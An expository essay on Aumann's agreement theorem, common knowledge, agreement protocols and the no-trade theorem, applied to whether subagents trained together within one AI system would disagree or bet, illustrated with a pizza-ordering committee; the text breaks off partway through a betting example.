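# Common Priors, Agreement and Betting Among Subagents Trained Together

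## Background: subagents, priors and internal bets

A composite agent is a system whose behaviour results from several parts acting, trading or bargaining together. Each part is a subagent, which an observer can model as having its own beliefs and goals. Committees and markets are familiar examples of composite agents, and some researchers describe human minds and trained neural networks the same way.

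Parties whose beliefs differ can often find a bet that both want to make. Two results from economics limit when this can happen. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree about an event once their estimates of its probability are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey later proved that private information alone gives people with the same starting probabilities no reason to bet against each other. Subagents trained together seem likely to share starting probabilities, but it is not obvious whether they do or what follows if they don't.

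### Why anyone models one agent as several

Agents are usually described as maximising a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome. Coherence theorems support this description by showing, roughly, that a system either behaves as if it maximised some utility function or wastes resources. Financial markets look like an exception. They are hard to exploit, yet the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a market of utility maximisers need not have a utility function of its own, because the trades it will accept depend on how it reached its present holdings. He proposed a committee of utility-maximising subagents as a better model of such systems. He later withdrew part of the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using the following example.

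John and David have to share one pizza. They hold some pizza now, and three times they get an offer to swap it for another with a randomly chosen topping. They accept only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are these:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If the pair holds mushroom, John vetoes anchovy. If it holds anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. So the pair has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni. A utility function would have to give all three the same number, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The pair's choices therefore don't fit any single utility function, though they exactly fit a model with two utility functions and a veto rule. The same is true if John and David are two parts of one program that places the order.

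Wentworth withdrew the claim that such a committee wastes nothing. Before any offers arrive, John could agree to stop vetoing the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David could agree to stop vetoing the move from anchovy to pepperoni. They can set the probability that each agreement takes effect so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. Subagents therefore have a reason to make contracts that lead them to behave like a single utility maximiser.

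*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that its argument assumes John and David have the same beliefs about which offers will come. If they do not, there may be no pair of probabilities that attracts both, though their disagreement makes other contracts possible, including bets. The case for merging subagents into one agent therefore depends on an assumption about beliefs that the pizza example does not test.

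A different motive comes from machine learning. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word-piece a language model might produce. They combine the distributions by raising each to the power of its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling so that the total is one. Most modern networks end in a layer that adds up scores and converts the sum into probabilities, and splitting those scores into a sum is equivalent to this multiplication. A network can therefore be decomposed mathematically into subagents even if training hasn't produced distinct parts that hold beliefs and pursue goals.

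### Priors, partitions and common knowledge

To say when two subagents disagree, we need a list of the ways things might be. Each of these is a state, a complete description of everything relevant. Suppose two offers are coming, each for either pepperoni or anchovy. There are then four possible states, α, β, γ and δ. Together they form the state space, and any set of states is an event. For instance, "the two offers match" is the event {α, δ}.

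A prior is the set of probabilities a subagent assigns to the states before it takes in its private information. John and David both give each state probability 1/4, so they have a common prior. Each forms his later beliefs by conditioning this shared distribution on what he has learned.

John and David learn different things. John will hear the first offer early, while David has asked the pizzeria to ring him only if both offers are for anchovy. Each arrangement divides the state space into cells, and this division is called an information partition. A subagent knows which cell contains the true state but can't tell apart the states within it. By the test in Bonanno's (2015) game theory textbook, a subagent knows an event if every state in its present cell belongs to that event.

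A posterior is the probability a subagent gives an event after conditioning its prior on its private information. For an event A and a cell P, it equals p(A ∩ P) / p(P), the prior probability that both hold divided by the prior probability of the cell. For the event that the offers match, the calculation comes out like this:

| State | First offer | Second offer | John's cell | David's cell | John's posterior | David's posterior |
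|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | pepperoni | pepperoni | {α, β} | {α, β, γ} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| β | pepperoni | anchovy | {α, β} | {α, β, γ} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| γ | anchovy | pepperoni | {γ, δ} | {α, β, γ} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| δ | anchovy | anchovy | {γ, δ} | {δ} | 1/2 | 1 |

The example takes its states, partitions and event from Aumann and adds the pizza. If the true state is α, John assigns the event probability 1/2 and David assigns it 1/3. John knows David's probability because it is 1/3 in both α and β, the states John cannot tell apart. David knows John's because it is 1/2 in α, β and γ, which David cannot tell apart. So two subagents with a common prior can assign different probabilities to the same event and both know that they do.

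An event is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. David's posterior is not common knowledge, because David cannot rule out state γ, and in γ John could not rule out δ, where David's posterior is 1. David therefore does not know that John knows that David's posterior is 1/3.

We can test for common knowledge without checking the endless chain. Merging overlapping cells of the two partitions until none overlap gives the meet, which is the partitions' finest common coarsening. An event is common knowledge in a state if it contains the whole cell of the meet that includes that state. Here John's {α, β} overlaps David's {α, β, γ}, which overlaps John's {γ, δ}, so the meet has a single cell holding all four states. John's posterior is common knowledge because it is 1/2 in every state, but David's is not.

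If the pizzeria now announces the first offer to both of them, John learns nothing new about the pizza, but David's partition becomes {α, β}, {γ}, {δ}, and the meet splits into {α, β} and {γ, δ}. In state α it is now common knowledge that the first offer was pepperoni, and David's posterior rises to 1/2.

A public announcement can matter even when every listener already knows its content. In an example of Bonanno's, three students wear red hats, and each sees the other two hats but not her own. They know that each hat is either red or white, and each can see that not all of them are white. However often their professor asks, none can work out the colour of her own hat. Then he announces that the hats are not all white and asks again, one student at a time. The first says she does not know, the second says the same, and the third now knows that hers is red. Before the announcement, everyone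 knew that the hats were not all white, and everyone knew that everyone knew it, but not everyone knew that everyone knew that everyone knew it.

Whether subagents inside a machine have common knowledge therefore depends on how information reaches them. A record that all of them read, and that each can count on the others reading, works like the professor's announcement. Separate channels may keep every subagent well informed about the others without producing common knowledge.

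### What subagents could stake

A bet needs a stake, and most systems contain no internal money. The most natural substitute is decision weight, the share of influence a subagent has over what the composite agent does. John's veto is a crude form of it. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study a machine that acts for several parties, starting from the familiar rule of maximising a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. These weights are decision weights, as are the exponents in the model of Lee and colleagues. A subagent that loses a bet staked in decision weight has less influence over the next choice.

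Subagents could also stake a share of the outcome. In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who disagree about what colour it will be. They can have the robot give the whole cake to whichever turns out to be right. Another possible stake is computation, such as processor time, memory, or the number of plans a subagent may examine before the system acts. Subagents with quite different goals would value it, much as people with different goals value money.

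Somebody or something also has to settle the bet. Critch and Russell imagine two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects none of their other decisions, but it matters a great deal to whoever holds the money. The machine can hold the stakes and settle the bet. An earlier paper by Critch, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), describes a machine as a kind of bet-settling device when it serves players with different beliefs. No subagent has to propose a wager, because a policy that favours one subagent after one observation and its rival after another has the same effect.

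### Speculative bets and other exchanges

A speculative bet is an exchange that the parties accept only because their beliefs differ, with no gain from insurance or from different tastes. The Michael Jackson bet is a nearly pure example.

The pizza committee can produce one too. Suppose John's prior stays the same, but David believes that each offer independently has a 3/4 chance of being anchovy. David now assigns probability 9/16 to state δ, in which both offers are anchovy, while John still assigns it 1/4. They have different priors, since they disagree before either has learned anything, and no single distribution yields both men's beliefs. Suppose they bet on δ at even odds, the loser gives up his veto over tomorrow's pizza, and each would dislike losing his veto as much as he would like the other to lose his. David bets on δ and thinks he will win with probability 9/16, while John bets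 against it and thinks he will win with probability 3/4. Both expect to gain from a transfer that creates nothing. If they assigned the same probability to δ, at most one of them could expect to gain.

Many exchanges that look like bets do not depend on disagreement. David, who loves anchovy, might give John a small favour in return for John's veto on days when no anchovy is on offer. This is insurance, and it can suit two people with identical beliefs if one of them minds the risk more. The contract in which John and David each waive a veto also works when their beliefs agree, because it depends on their different tastes. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, makes the same distinction for the stock market, where a trader who needs cash or earns a commission has a non-speculative reason to trade.

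A workable test of whether an exchange is a purely speculative bet is to give the parties the same beliefs, change nothing else, and see whether both still want it. If they do, it was not purely speculative. The test requires beliefs and goals that can vary separately, which not every model of subagents allows. In the version that Lee and colleagues develop furthest, a subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, so two subagents with the same beliefs also have the same goals. We can learn a good deal from such a model about whether subagents gain from combining, but we cannot use it to isolate a speculative bet.

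### Three claims

Whether subagents trained together would bet against each other depends on three claims: that shared training gives them a common prior, that a common prior rules out speculative bets, and that different priors make such bets possible. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

The claim about training resembles an older view in economics. Aumann reports that Harsanyi, a founder of the theory of games with incomplete information, held that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Two subagents shaped by the same data seem close to that case. But Lee and colleagues observe that a language model learns to approximate many authors, each with a distinct distribution over text, so one training process might well produce many priors. Disagreement between subagents would not show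 that their priors differ. John and David had a common prior and still disagreed in state α, because they had learned different things.

The claim that a common prior rules out speculative bets applies to idealised reasoners. It depends on the parties updating correctly and on certain facts being common knowledge between them. That different priors make such bets possible again seems almost trivial after the wager over David's anchovies. It is harder to say how much the parties would stake, and whether they would still disagree after learning of their disagreement. Critch and Russell assume that they would, since the parties in their model know each other's beliefs and have no wish to revise their own any further.

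Theorems can establish what follows from having or lacking a common prior, but not whether training produces one. Formal models of conflict and of composite agents take the priors as given and derive the consequences, such as a damaging fight or a shift in decision weight. Arguments about where priors come from can clarify what a shared origin would have to include to count as a shared prior. Laboratory experimenters can give people a common prior and observe whether they refuse to bet, but people are at best an analogy for parts of a network. Only measurements on trained models bear directly on how shared training affects belief, and even these record probabilities the model has already formed, from which researchers must still infer the prior.

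## The agreement theorem: a common prior rules out known disagreement

John and David could disagree in state α, despite their common prior, because David's posterior was not common knowledge. Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior and their posteriors are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. His theorem is about opinions, not trades or bets.

### The proof

Let A be the event, p the common prior, and P the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Suppose it is common knowledge that John's posterior for A is q₁ and David's is q₂. An event is common knowledge only if it contains all of P, so John's posterior is q₁ and David's is q₂ in every state in P. Adding probabilities over each person's information cells within P then shows that q₁ = q₂.

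1. P consists of whole cells of John's partition, which do not overlap. Call them P₁, P₂ and so on.
2. In each of these cells John's posterior is q₁, so p(A ∩ Pⱼ) / p(Pⱼ) = q₁, which means that p(A ∩ Pⱼ) = q₁ · p(Pⱼ).
3. Adding these equations over all the cells gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁ · p(P). So q₁ equals p(A ∩ P) / p(P), the probability of A given P.
4. P also consists of whole cells of David's partition. The same steps give q₂ = p(A ∩ P) / p(P), so q₁ = q₂.

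As an analogy, suppose the pupils in a class sit in rows and columns. If half the pupils in every row wear glasses, then half the class does. It cannot also be true that a third of the pupils in every column wear glasses, because then a third of the class would. John's cells are like the rows, David's are like the columns, and the common prior means that both divide up the same class. If David had a different prior, step 4 would give the probability of A given P under his own prior, which need not equal John's.

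The proof doesn't restrict what the two have learned, so their evidence can be quite different. It also explains the disagreement in state α. With a common prior, their average posteriors over P must match, even when the posteriors themselves do not. David's posterior was 1/3 in three of the four states and 1 in the other, so its average was 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. John's posterior was 1/2 in every state, so its average was also 1/2.

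Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* draws a strange consequence from a related result by the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they have a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, though he might go to 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. People who argue rarely expect to move each other that far.

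The proof also assumes that each party knows how the other's partition divides the states. Aumann argued that this assumption does not restrict the theorem, because a full description of a state already includes what each person learns in it. Aaronson objects that if Alice's and Bob's brains store n bits each, reasoning about all the possible states of those brains seems to require a brain that stores more than n bits. He leaves the problem unresolved, though he thinks only a tiny portion of a brain is likely to matter for any one topic. Subagents that share one machine's memory would face the same problem.

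### Reaching agreement by announcing opinions

Posteriors are not usually common knowledge at first. They can become so if the parties take turns announcing their posteriors and each updates on the other's announcements. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied this process in *We Can't Disagree Forever*.

Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and the event of interest is {3, 4}. John's partition is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}. David's is {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}. The true state is 1.

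| Step | Speaker | Announcement | States it publicly rules out | States publicly left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | David | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | John | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | David | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

John first says 1/3 because one of his three possible states is in the event. He would also have said 1/3 in states 4, 5 and 6, but 0 in states 7, 8 and 9, so it is now common knowledge that the state is one of the first six. David already knew this. He says 1/2 because two of his four possible states are in the event. He would have said 0 in state 5 or 6, so everyone can rule those out too.

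John already knew that too, so he repeats 1/3, and this repetition changes David's mind. If the true state were 4, John would have begun with {4, 5, 6}, David's announcement would have left him with only state 4, and John would now have said 1. David can therefore rule out state 4, which leaves him with {1, 2, 3}, and he moves to 1/3.

With finitely many states, an exchange like this must end in agreement. Each announcement either lets someone rule out a state or teaches nobody anything. Only finitely many states can be ruled out, so eventually neither party learns anything from the other's announcement. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

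For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct an example in which the two agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. An observer who sees two subagents repeat conflicting estimates therefore cannot conclude that they have stopped learning from each other or that their priors differ.

Progress can be slow because a posterior carries much less information than the evidence behind it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias is unknown. Two people think every bias equally likely, and each has tossed the coin in private. Someone who has seen one head gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and so does someone who has seen three heads and one tail. If each knows that the other tossed once, and they announce 2/3 and 1/3, both can work out that the tosses were one head and one tail and move to 1/2. If neither knows how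 many times the other tossed, each may reasonably give more weight to his own tosses, and one round of revision may not bring them together, though further rounds will.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the parties have used all their combined information. They do in the nine-state example, because pooling their information directly would also leave {1, 2, 3}. But suppose John hears only the first pizza offer and David hears only the second. Each then gives probability 1/2 to the offers matching, whatever he hears. Their posteriors are equal and common knowledge from the start, so announcing them changes nothing. If they told each other what they heard, they would know whether the offers matched.

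Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, worked out when equal posteriors can be common knowledge in this way. There has to be a finite event at which it is common knowledge that the parties cannot tell whether the event in question occurred. This must remain true once the finite event becomes common knowledge. For the matching offers, the set of all four states meets both conditions.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis regard cases where announcing posteriors conveys less than pooling information as rare, and a small change to the pizza example suggests why. Suppose the four states have probabilities 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. John's posterior is now about 0.510 if the first offer is pepperoni and about 0.490 if it is anchovy, so David can infer the offer from John's posterior. This works only if John announces enough digits, because David learns nothing if John rounds to 0.5.

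### How much the parties must say and compute

Aaronson's results contradicted his initial conjecture that honest, rational people disagree because an exchange that would eventually end in agreement can still take too long to matter.

He considers two parties who estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability, and take turns announcing their current estimates. They need at most 1/(δε²) messages for their estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as judged by their common prior. For example, they need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability at least 3/4. The bound does not depend on how much either party knows. This is unusual, because two parties who hold n bits each must exchange a number of bits proportional to n to approximate a typical function of all those bits.

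The proof tracks the square of a party's estimate, averaged over all the states. Learning spreads estimates out without changing their average. If an estimate of 1/2 becomes either 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, its average is still 1/2, but its average square rises from 1/4 to 5/16. The rise of 1/16 is the square of the change. When Alice announces her estimate, the average square of Bob's new estimate exceeds the average square of hers by the average squared gap between the two. As long as they are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so they can be that far apart for at most 1/(δε²) messages.

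An exact estimate could have endless digits, so counting messages could hide how much the parties communicate. Aaronson therefore has each party send only "high", "medium" or "low", which takes two bits, to describe their estimate relative to that of an imaginary onlooker who has the same prior and hears every message but has no private information. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), but the constant in his proof, which he did not try to improve, is 3,072. For ε = δ = 1/4, the guaranteed maximum therefore rises from 64 messages to almost 200,000.

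These figures are upper bounds, so agreement may require less communication. The best lower bound Aaronson could prove for all protocols grows only as log(1/ε), which is far smaller. He also constructs cases in which announcing estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while a different protocol needs only two short, deliberately noisy messages. For N parties who can talk only to their neighbours in a network, the upper bound becomes a multiple of Nd²/(δε²), where d is the greatest number of links a message must cross.

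All these guarantees describe what the parties can expect when they start talking, so in some states they may still disagree at the end. Aaronson conjectures that agreement within ε in every state would sometimes require exchanging a number of bits proportional to n. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the shared estimate is accurate, since a common prior may be a bad one.

Computation is a harder problem than communication. To update exactly, Alice might have to sum over a number of states that grows exponentially with n. Aaronson assumes only that each party can calculate the quantity of interest in any given state, and can draw random states from its own posterior or from the posterior the other party would have in a given state. Alice can then estimate Bob's reasoning by sampling. She draws states that she thinks possible, then for each of them draws states that Bob would think possible,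 and so on, with one layer for each message.

Sampling leaves small errors, which can change a message when an estimate lies close to a threshold. The parties mask these errors by adding random noise to everything they send. Aaronson counts the result as a success only if a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows everything both parties know, is almost unable to distinguish the conversation from one between perfect Bayesians.

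The parties can pass this test with a number of sampling steps that does not depend on n but grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 1/2, a very loose standard of agreement, the number of steps exceeds 2 to the power 36,864. Aaronson concedes that the procedure is impractical but expects better ones to exist, particularly for parties that can draw samples consistent with the messages they have heard.

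He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, so the question is again where differences in priors come from. He makes a strong case that communication is not a major barrier. He also shows that the computation required need not grow with the amount the parties know, but subagents with limited computing power could still have a common prior and disagree because neither can finish the calculation.

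### When common knowledge is only approximate

Common knowledge is hard to achieve when messages can get lost. If Alice's message might not arrive, Bob has to confirm it, then Alice has to confirm his confirmation, without end. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition, common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on. Aumann's theorem holds approximately under this condition. If two parties have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p).

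The reasoning closely follows Aumann's. Common p-belief means that there is an event C, containing the true state, throughout which John's posterior for A is q₁, David's is q₂, and both men give C probability at least p. John's posterior is q₁ in each of his cells that overlap C, so the probability of A given the union of those cells is also q₁. C has probability at least p given that union, so narrowing from the union to C changes the probability of A by at most 1 − p. This means q₁ is within 1 − p of the probability of A given C. The same is true of q₂, so q₁ and q₂ differ by at most 2(1 − p).

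When p is 0.99, the posteriors can differ by at most 0.02. When p is 0.9, the limit is 0.2, and when p is 0.5, the bound rules out no difference at all. Subagents that communicate over a slightly unreliable channel may therefore be close to agreement if they are nearly sure of each other's estimates at every level.

### What the parties must know about each other

People often summarise Aumann's theorem as the claim that a common prior and commonly known posteriors guarantee agreement. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds that the proof needs more. The parties must also commonly know:

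- which prior they share;
- that each of them updates by conditioning;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- that each of them updates only on true propositions.

For each of these, Lederman constructs a case in which the parties lack the common knowledge in question and knowingly disagree, even though they have a common prior and reason impeccably in the actual state.

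Common knowledge of the prior matters most for subagents trained together. Lederman's example has six states and two people, Evens and Odds. Evens has a prior that gives every state probability 1/6. Odds has the same prior in states 1, 2 and 3, but in states 4, 5 and 6 his prior gives state 5 probability 4/9 and every other state 1/9. They consider the event that the state's number is even.

| True state | Evens's cell | Odds's cell | Odds's prior | Evens's posterior | Odds's posterior |
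|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | uniform | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} | uniform | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} | uniform | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | {3, 4} | {4, 5, 6} | favours state 5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | {5, 6} | {4, 5, 6} | favours state 5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 6 | {5, 6} | {4, 5, 6} | favours state 5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Suppose the true state is 1. Evens and Odds have the same prior, and both condition on it correctly. In every state, Evens's posterior is 1/2 and Odds's is 1/3, so their posteriors are common knowledge but different.

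The cause is a prior that Odds has in other states but not in state 1. If his prior were uniform in every state, his posterior would be 2/3 in states 4, 5 and 6 and would no longer be common knowledge. In state 1, Odds knows that he and Evens share a prior, but he cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, Evens could not rule out state 4, where their priors differ.

Parties can commonly know that they have the same prior and still have a known disagreement, as in Lederman's second example. Leo and Ulrich have the same prior as each other in every state, so this is common knowledge, but which prior they have depends on the state. Leo's posterior for a certain event is always 2/3 and Ulrich's is always 1/2. Lederman can extend the example so that they also know the prior to any finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" and still disagree.

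He compares this to scientists whose similar education gave them the same prior. They might be certain they share it without knowing exactly what probabilities it assigns. Subagents would be in a similar position if training gave them identical priors but no way to inspect them. Identical priors would then not be enough to rule out known disagreement.

Aumann's theorem still holds, because his model uses one prior for all states, which makes that prior common knowledge. Lederman's examples do invalidate the inference from a known disagreement to a difference in priors, but how often such cases arise is less clear. The example of Evens and Odds depends on an exact probability. If the second prior gave state 5 slightly more or less than 4/9 of the probability, Odds's posterior would depend on his cell. Evens would learn that cell when Odds announced his posterior, and in state 1 a few more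 announcements would bring them both to 1/2. Lederman admits that his finite examples feel artificial. He thinks that in realistic cases people are unsure of a prior across a whole range of values, and these cases need more mathematics than he gives.

His example about conditioning has a similar structure. Arnheim and Diotima have a uniform prior over six states, and everyone knows it. Arnheim's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, Diotima's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, and the event is {1, 6}. Arnheim's posterior is always 1/3. In state 1 Diotima correctly arrives at 1/2. In states 3 to 6 she should arrive at 1/4, but she updates badly and again arrives at 1/2. So in state 1 it is common knowledge that their posteriors are 1/3 and 1/2, even though both reason perfectly there. The possibility that Diotima updated badly is enough to allow known disagreement. Training does not guarantee that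 subagents update by conditioning, and it seems even less likely to give them common knowledge that they do.

A less familiar requirement is that people know what they know. In Lederman's example, Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect differences in height or width of less than 0.6 cm. An eight-sided die has selected one of six rectangles to show her, or one of two further cases in which a card narrows the choice to two rectangles. If she sees the 10 by 10 cm rectangle, she can rule out 10 by 11 but not 10.5 by 10.5. If it were 10.5 by 10.5, she could not rule out 10 by 11. So she knows that the rectangle is not 10 by 11 without knowing that she knows it. The sets of states she considers possible therefore don't form a partition, and the addition in Aumann's proof no longer works. A second observer, Walter, knows the set-up but sees nothing. His probability that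 the die selected one of the five outcomes Lederman labels extreme is 5/8, while Clarisse's is 1/2 whichever rectangle appears. They disagree even when the card appears and Clarisse knows that she knows everything she knows, because Walter cannot tell that the card has appeared.

Lederman's simplest case is about false beliefs. There are two states, α and β, and two people, called Yes and Maybe. Yes is certain of β whichever state is true, while Maybe considers both possible. If β is true, neither believes anything false. Yet Yes gives α probability 0, Maybe gives it a positive probability, and both facts are common belief. They disagree because Maybe allows that Yes could be mistaken. This situation must be common among people, and perhaps also among subagents that cannot check each other's inputs.

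### One message, two meanings

Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets have shown that people with a common prior can also agree to disagree if they interpret the same information differently. Suppose John and David both think a pizza is equally likely to measure 10, 12 or 14 inches, and the pizzeria tells them it is large. John thinks "large" means 12 inches or more, while David thinks it means 14. John now gives probability 1/2 to a 14-inch pizza, and David gives it probability 1.

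Aaronson answers this kind of case by arguing that a common prior would assign common probabilities to all the ways of reading an ambiguous sentence. If John and David both thought the two meanings of "large" equally likely, whatever the size of the pizza, the announcement would lead both of them to give probability 2/3 to 14 inches, and they would no longer disagree.

The answer works by strengthening the common prior condition, so that the prior has to cover what messages mean as well as the facts they describe. Subagents could have the same prior over the outside world and still differ about what an internal signal indicates. They would then have a common prior if our list of states left out the meanings of their signals, but not if it included them.

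### Agreement without a common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) looks for procedures that bring N people and AI systems to approximate agreement on M quantities when each starts with its own prior. In place of a common prior, the model assumes that everyone's information partition is common knowledge at every stage.

In the first part of the procedure, the parties announce their estimates and refine their partitions. After each round, they check whether one distribution could have produced all their current posteriors. When they find one, they adopt it as a common prior and continue with Aaronson's method. This can work even if the parties started with different priors, because their posteriors can become compatible once they have ruled out enough states. In the extreme case, everyone knows the true state, and the posteriors are compatible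 whatever the priors were.

Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of states in the largest problem. The first term bounds the number of messages needed to find a common prior. Each of the N parties can refine its partition fewer than D times, and each refinement may take a number of messages proportional to N. Nayebi's bound grows linearly with D, unlike Aaronson's, which does not depend on the number of states. If a state consists of 20 bits, D is about a million.

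Nayebi also proves that some problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits under any protocol. If the protocol constructs a common prior in this way and no single message shifts the probabilities too sharply, the lower bound also includes the number of states multiplied by a measure of how far apart the priors began.

One step in the upper bound looks doubtful. Nayebi argues that as long as the parties disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message and refine a partition. But in the earlier wager, John's prior gave two anchovy offers a probability of 1/4 and David's gave them 9/16, and the two men could announce these numbers to each other forever without ruling out a single state. Unless their messages contain more than estimates, they could agree only if one of them changed his prior without new evidence.

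In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) also do without a common prior and replace Bayesian updating with calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They require this to hold even among only those occasions when the other party has just made a particular forecast. Suppose that on many occasions John's forecast is 1/3 and David's is 1/2. They can't both be calibrated on those occasions, because the event would have to happen about a third of the time and also about half the time. This is the same argument as the one about rows and columns, with the actual frequency of the event in place of the common prior.

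Nayebi lists these protocols as suitable for parties with limited computing power, with explicit upper bounds but no lower bounds. Anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can also check calibration, which is a practical advantage over a common prior. Calibration is much less useful for a question that arises only once, because there is no frequency for the two forecasts to match.

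## The no-trade theorem: private information alone gives no reason to bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed that fully rational parties who differ only in their private information will turn down bets that would otherwise look good to both. Aumann's theorem applies only when opinions are common knowledge, and a bet seems to need much less. If John gives an event probability 1/2 and David gives it 1/3, each would expect to gain from a bet at odds in between, whether or not he knows the other's probability. In Milgrom and Stokey's opening example, a grain trader gets a private crop report halfway through the growing season and has to decide whether to speculate on it. Somebody must take the other side of her trade. If everyone has already made every exchange that suits their needs, that person can only be hoping to win, so his willingness to trade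 is evidence that she will lose.

### The theorem

Milgrom and Stokey split each state into two parts, θ and x. The first part, θ, is everything that affects what the parties own or want, such as whether the harvest fails. The second, x, is everything else, including the reports the parties receive, which matter only as evidence about θ. A θ-trade is an exchange whose terms depend on θ alone. A contract that pays if the harvest fails is a θ-trade, but a wager on the wording of the crop report is not.

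The theorem has these conditions:

- Every party is at least weakly risk-averse, so it never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average for certain.
- The starting allocation is ex ante efficient. Judged before private information arrives, no θ-trade would make one party better off without making another worse off.
- The parties have concordant beliefs. For any given θ, they all assign the same probability to each x.
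- When the parties could trade, it is common knowledge that the proposed θ-trade is feasible and that every party likes it at least as well as no trade. Feasible means that the amounts balance and nobody gives up more than they have.

Under these conditions every party is indifferent between the trade and no trade. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, nothing changes hands. This holds whether the parties haggle, hold an auction or use a market, and however much more one of them knows than another. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the line "I'd never join any club that would have me for a member."

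### The proof

Suppose the theorem is false, so that some trade meets the conditions and John strictly prefers it to no trade.

1. Let R be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Common knowledge means that in every state in R, each party likes the trade at least as well as no trade, given what it knows there. In at least one of John's cells within R, he likes it better.
2. Now go back to the time before anyone learned anything, and add a clause to the original agreement: if the state turns out to be in R, make this trade, and otherwise do nothing.
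3. R consists of whole cells of each party's partition. Averaging over those cells, each party expects to lose nothing from the clause, and John expects to gain.
4. The clause may not be a θ-trade, because whether the state is in R can depend on x. So for each θ, replace the amounts in the clause with their average over x. Since beliefs are concordant, everyone calculates the same averages, and the amounts still balance. Since everyone is risk-averse, nobody minds getting the average instead.
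5. The averaged clause is a θ-trade that helps John and hurts nobody. But the starting allocation was ex ante efficient, so no such θ-trade can exist.

When the parties are strictly risk-averse, even a trade that leaves them all indifferent leads to a contradiction, because they would all have preferred half of the averaged clause to their starting position.

The first three steps repeat Aumann's addition over cells, with expected gains in place of probabilities. The central idea, as Morris (2009) puts it in *Trade and Information*, is that an agent who is willing to trade whenever R occurs would also be willing if R were all he knew. If R were all anyone knew, nobody would have private information to trade on.

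### An even bet that both sides want

Milgrom and Stokey give an example with two payoff-relevant events, θ = 1 and θ = 2, and five signals. In the bet, David pays John a dollar if θ = 1, and John pays David a dollar if θ = 2. Both are risk-neutral and share the prior in the second and third columns of the table.

| x | Prior, θ = 1 | Prior, θ = 2 | John's cell | John's probability of winning | David's cell | David's probability of winning |
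|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {1} | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | {1, 2} | 5/9 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {2, 3} | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | {3, 4} | 2/3 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | {5} | 1/5 | {4, 5} | 5/9 |

Suppose x is 3. If both men are naive, they look only at their own information. Each thinks he will win with probability 2/3, so both accept.

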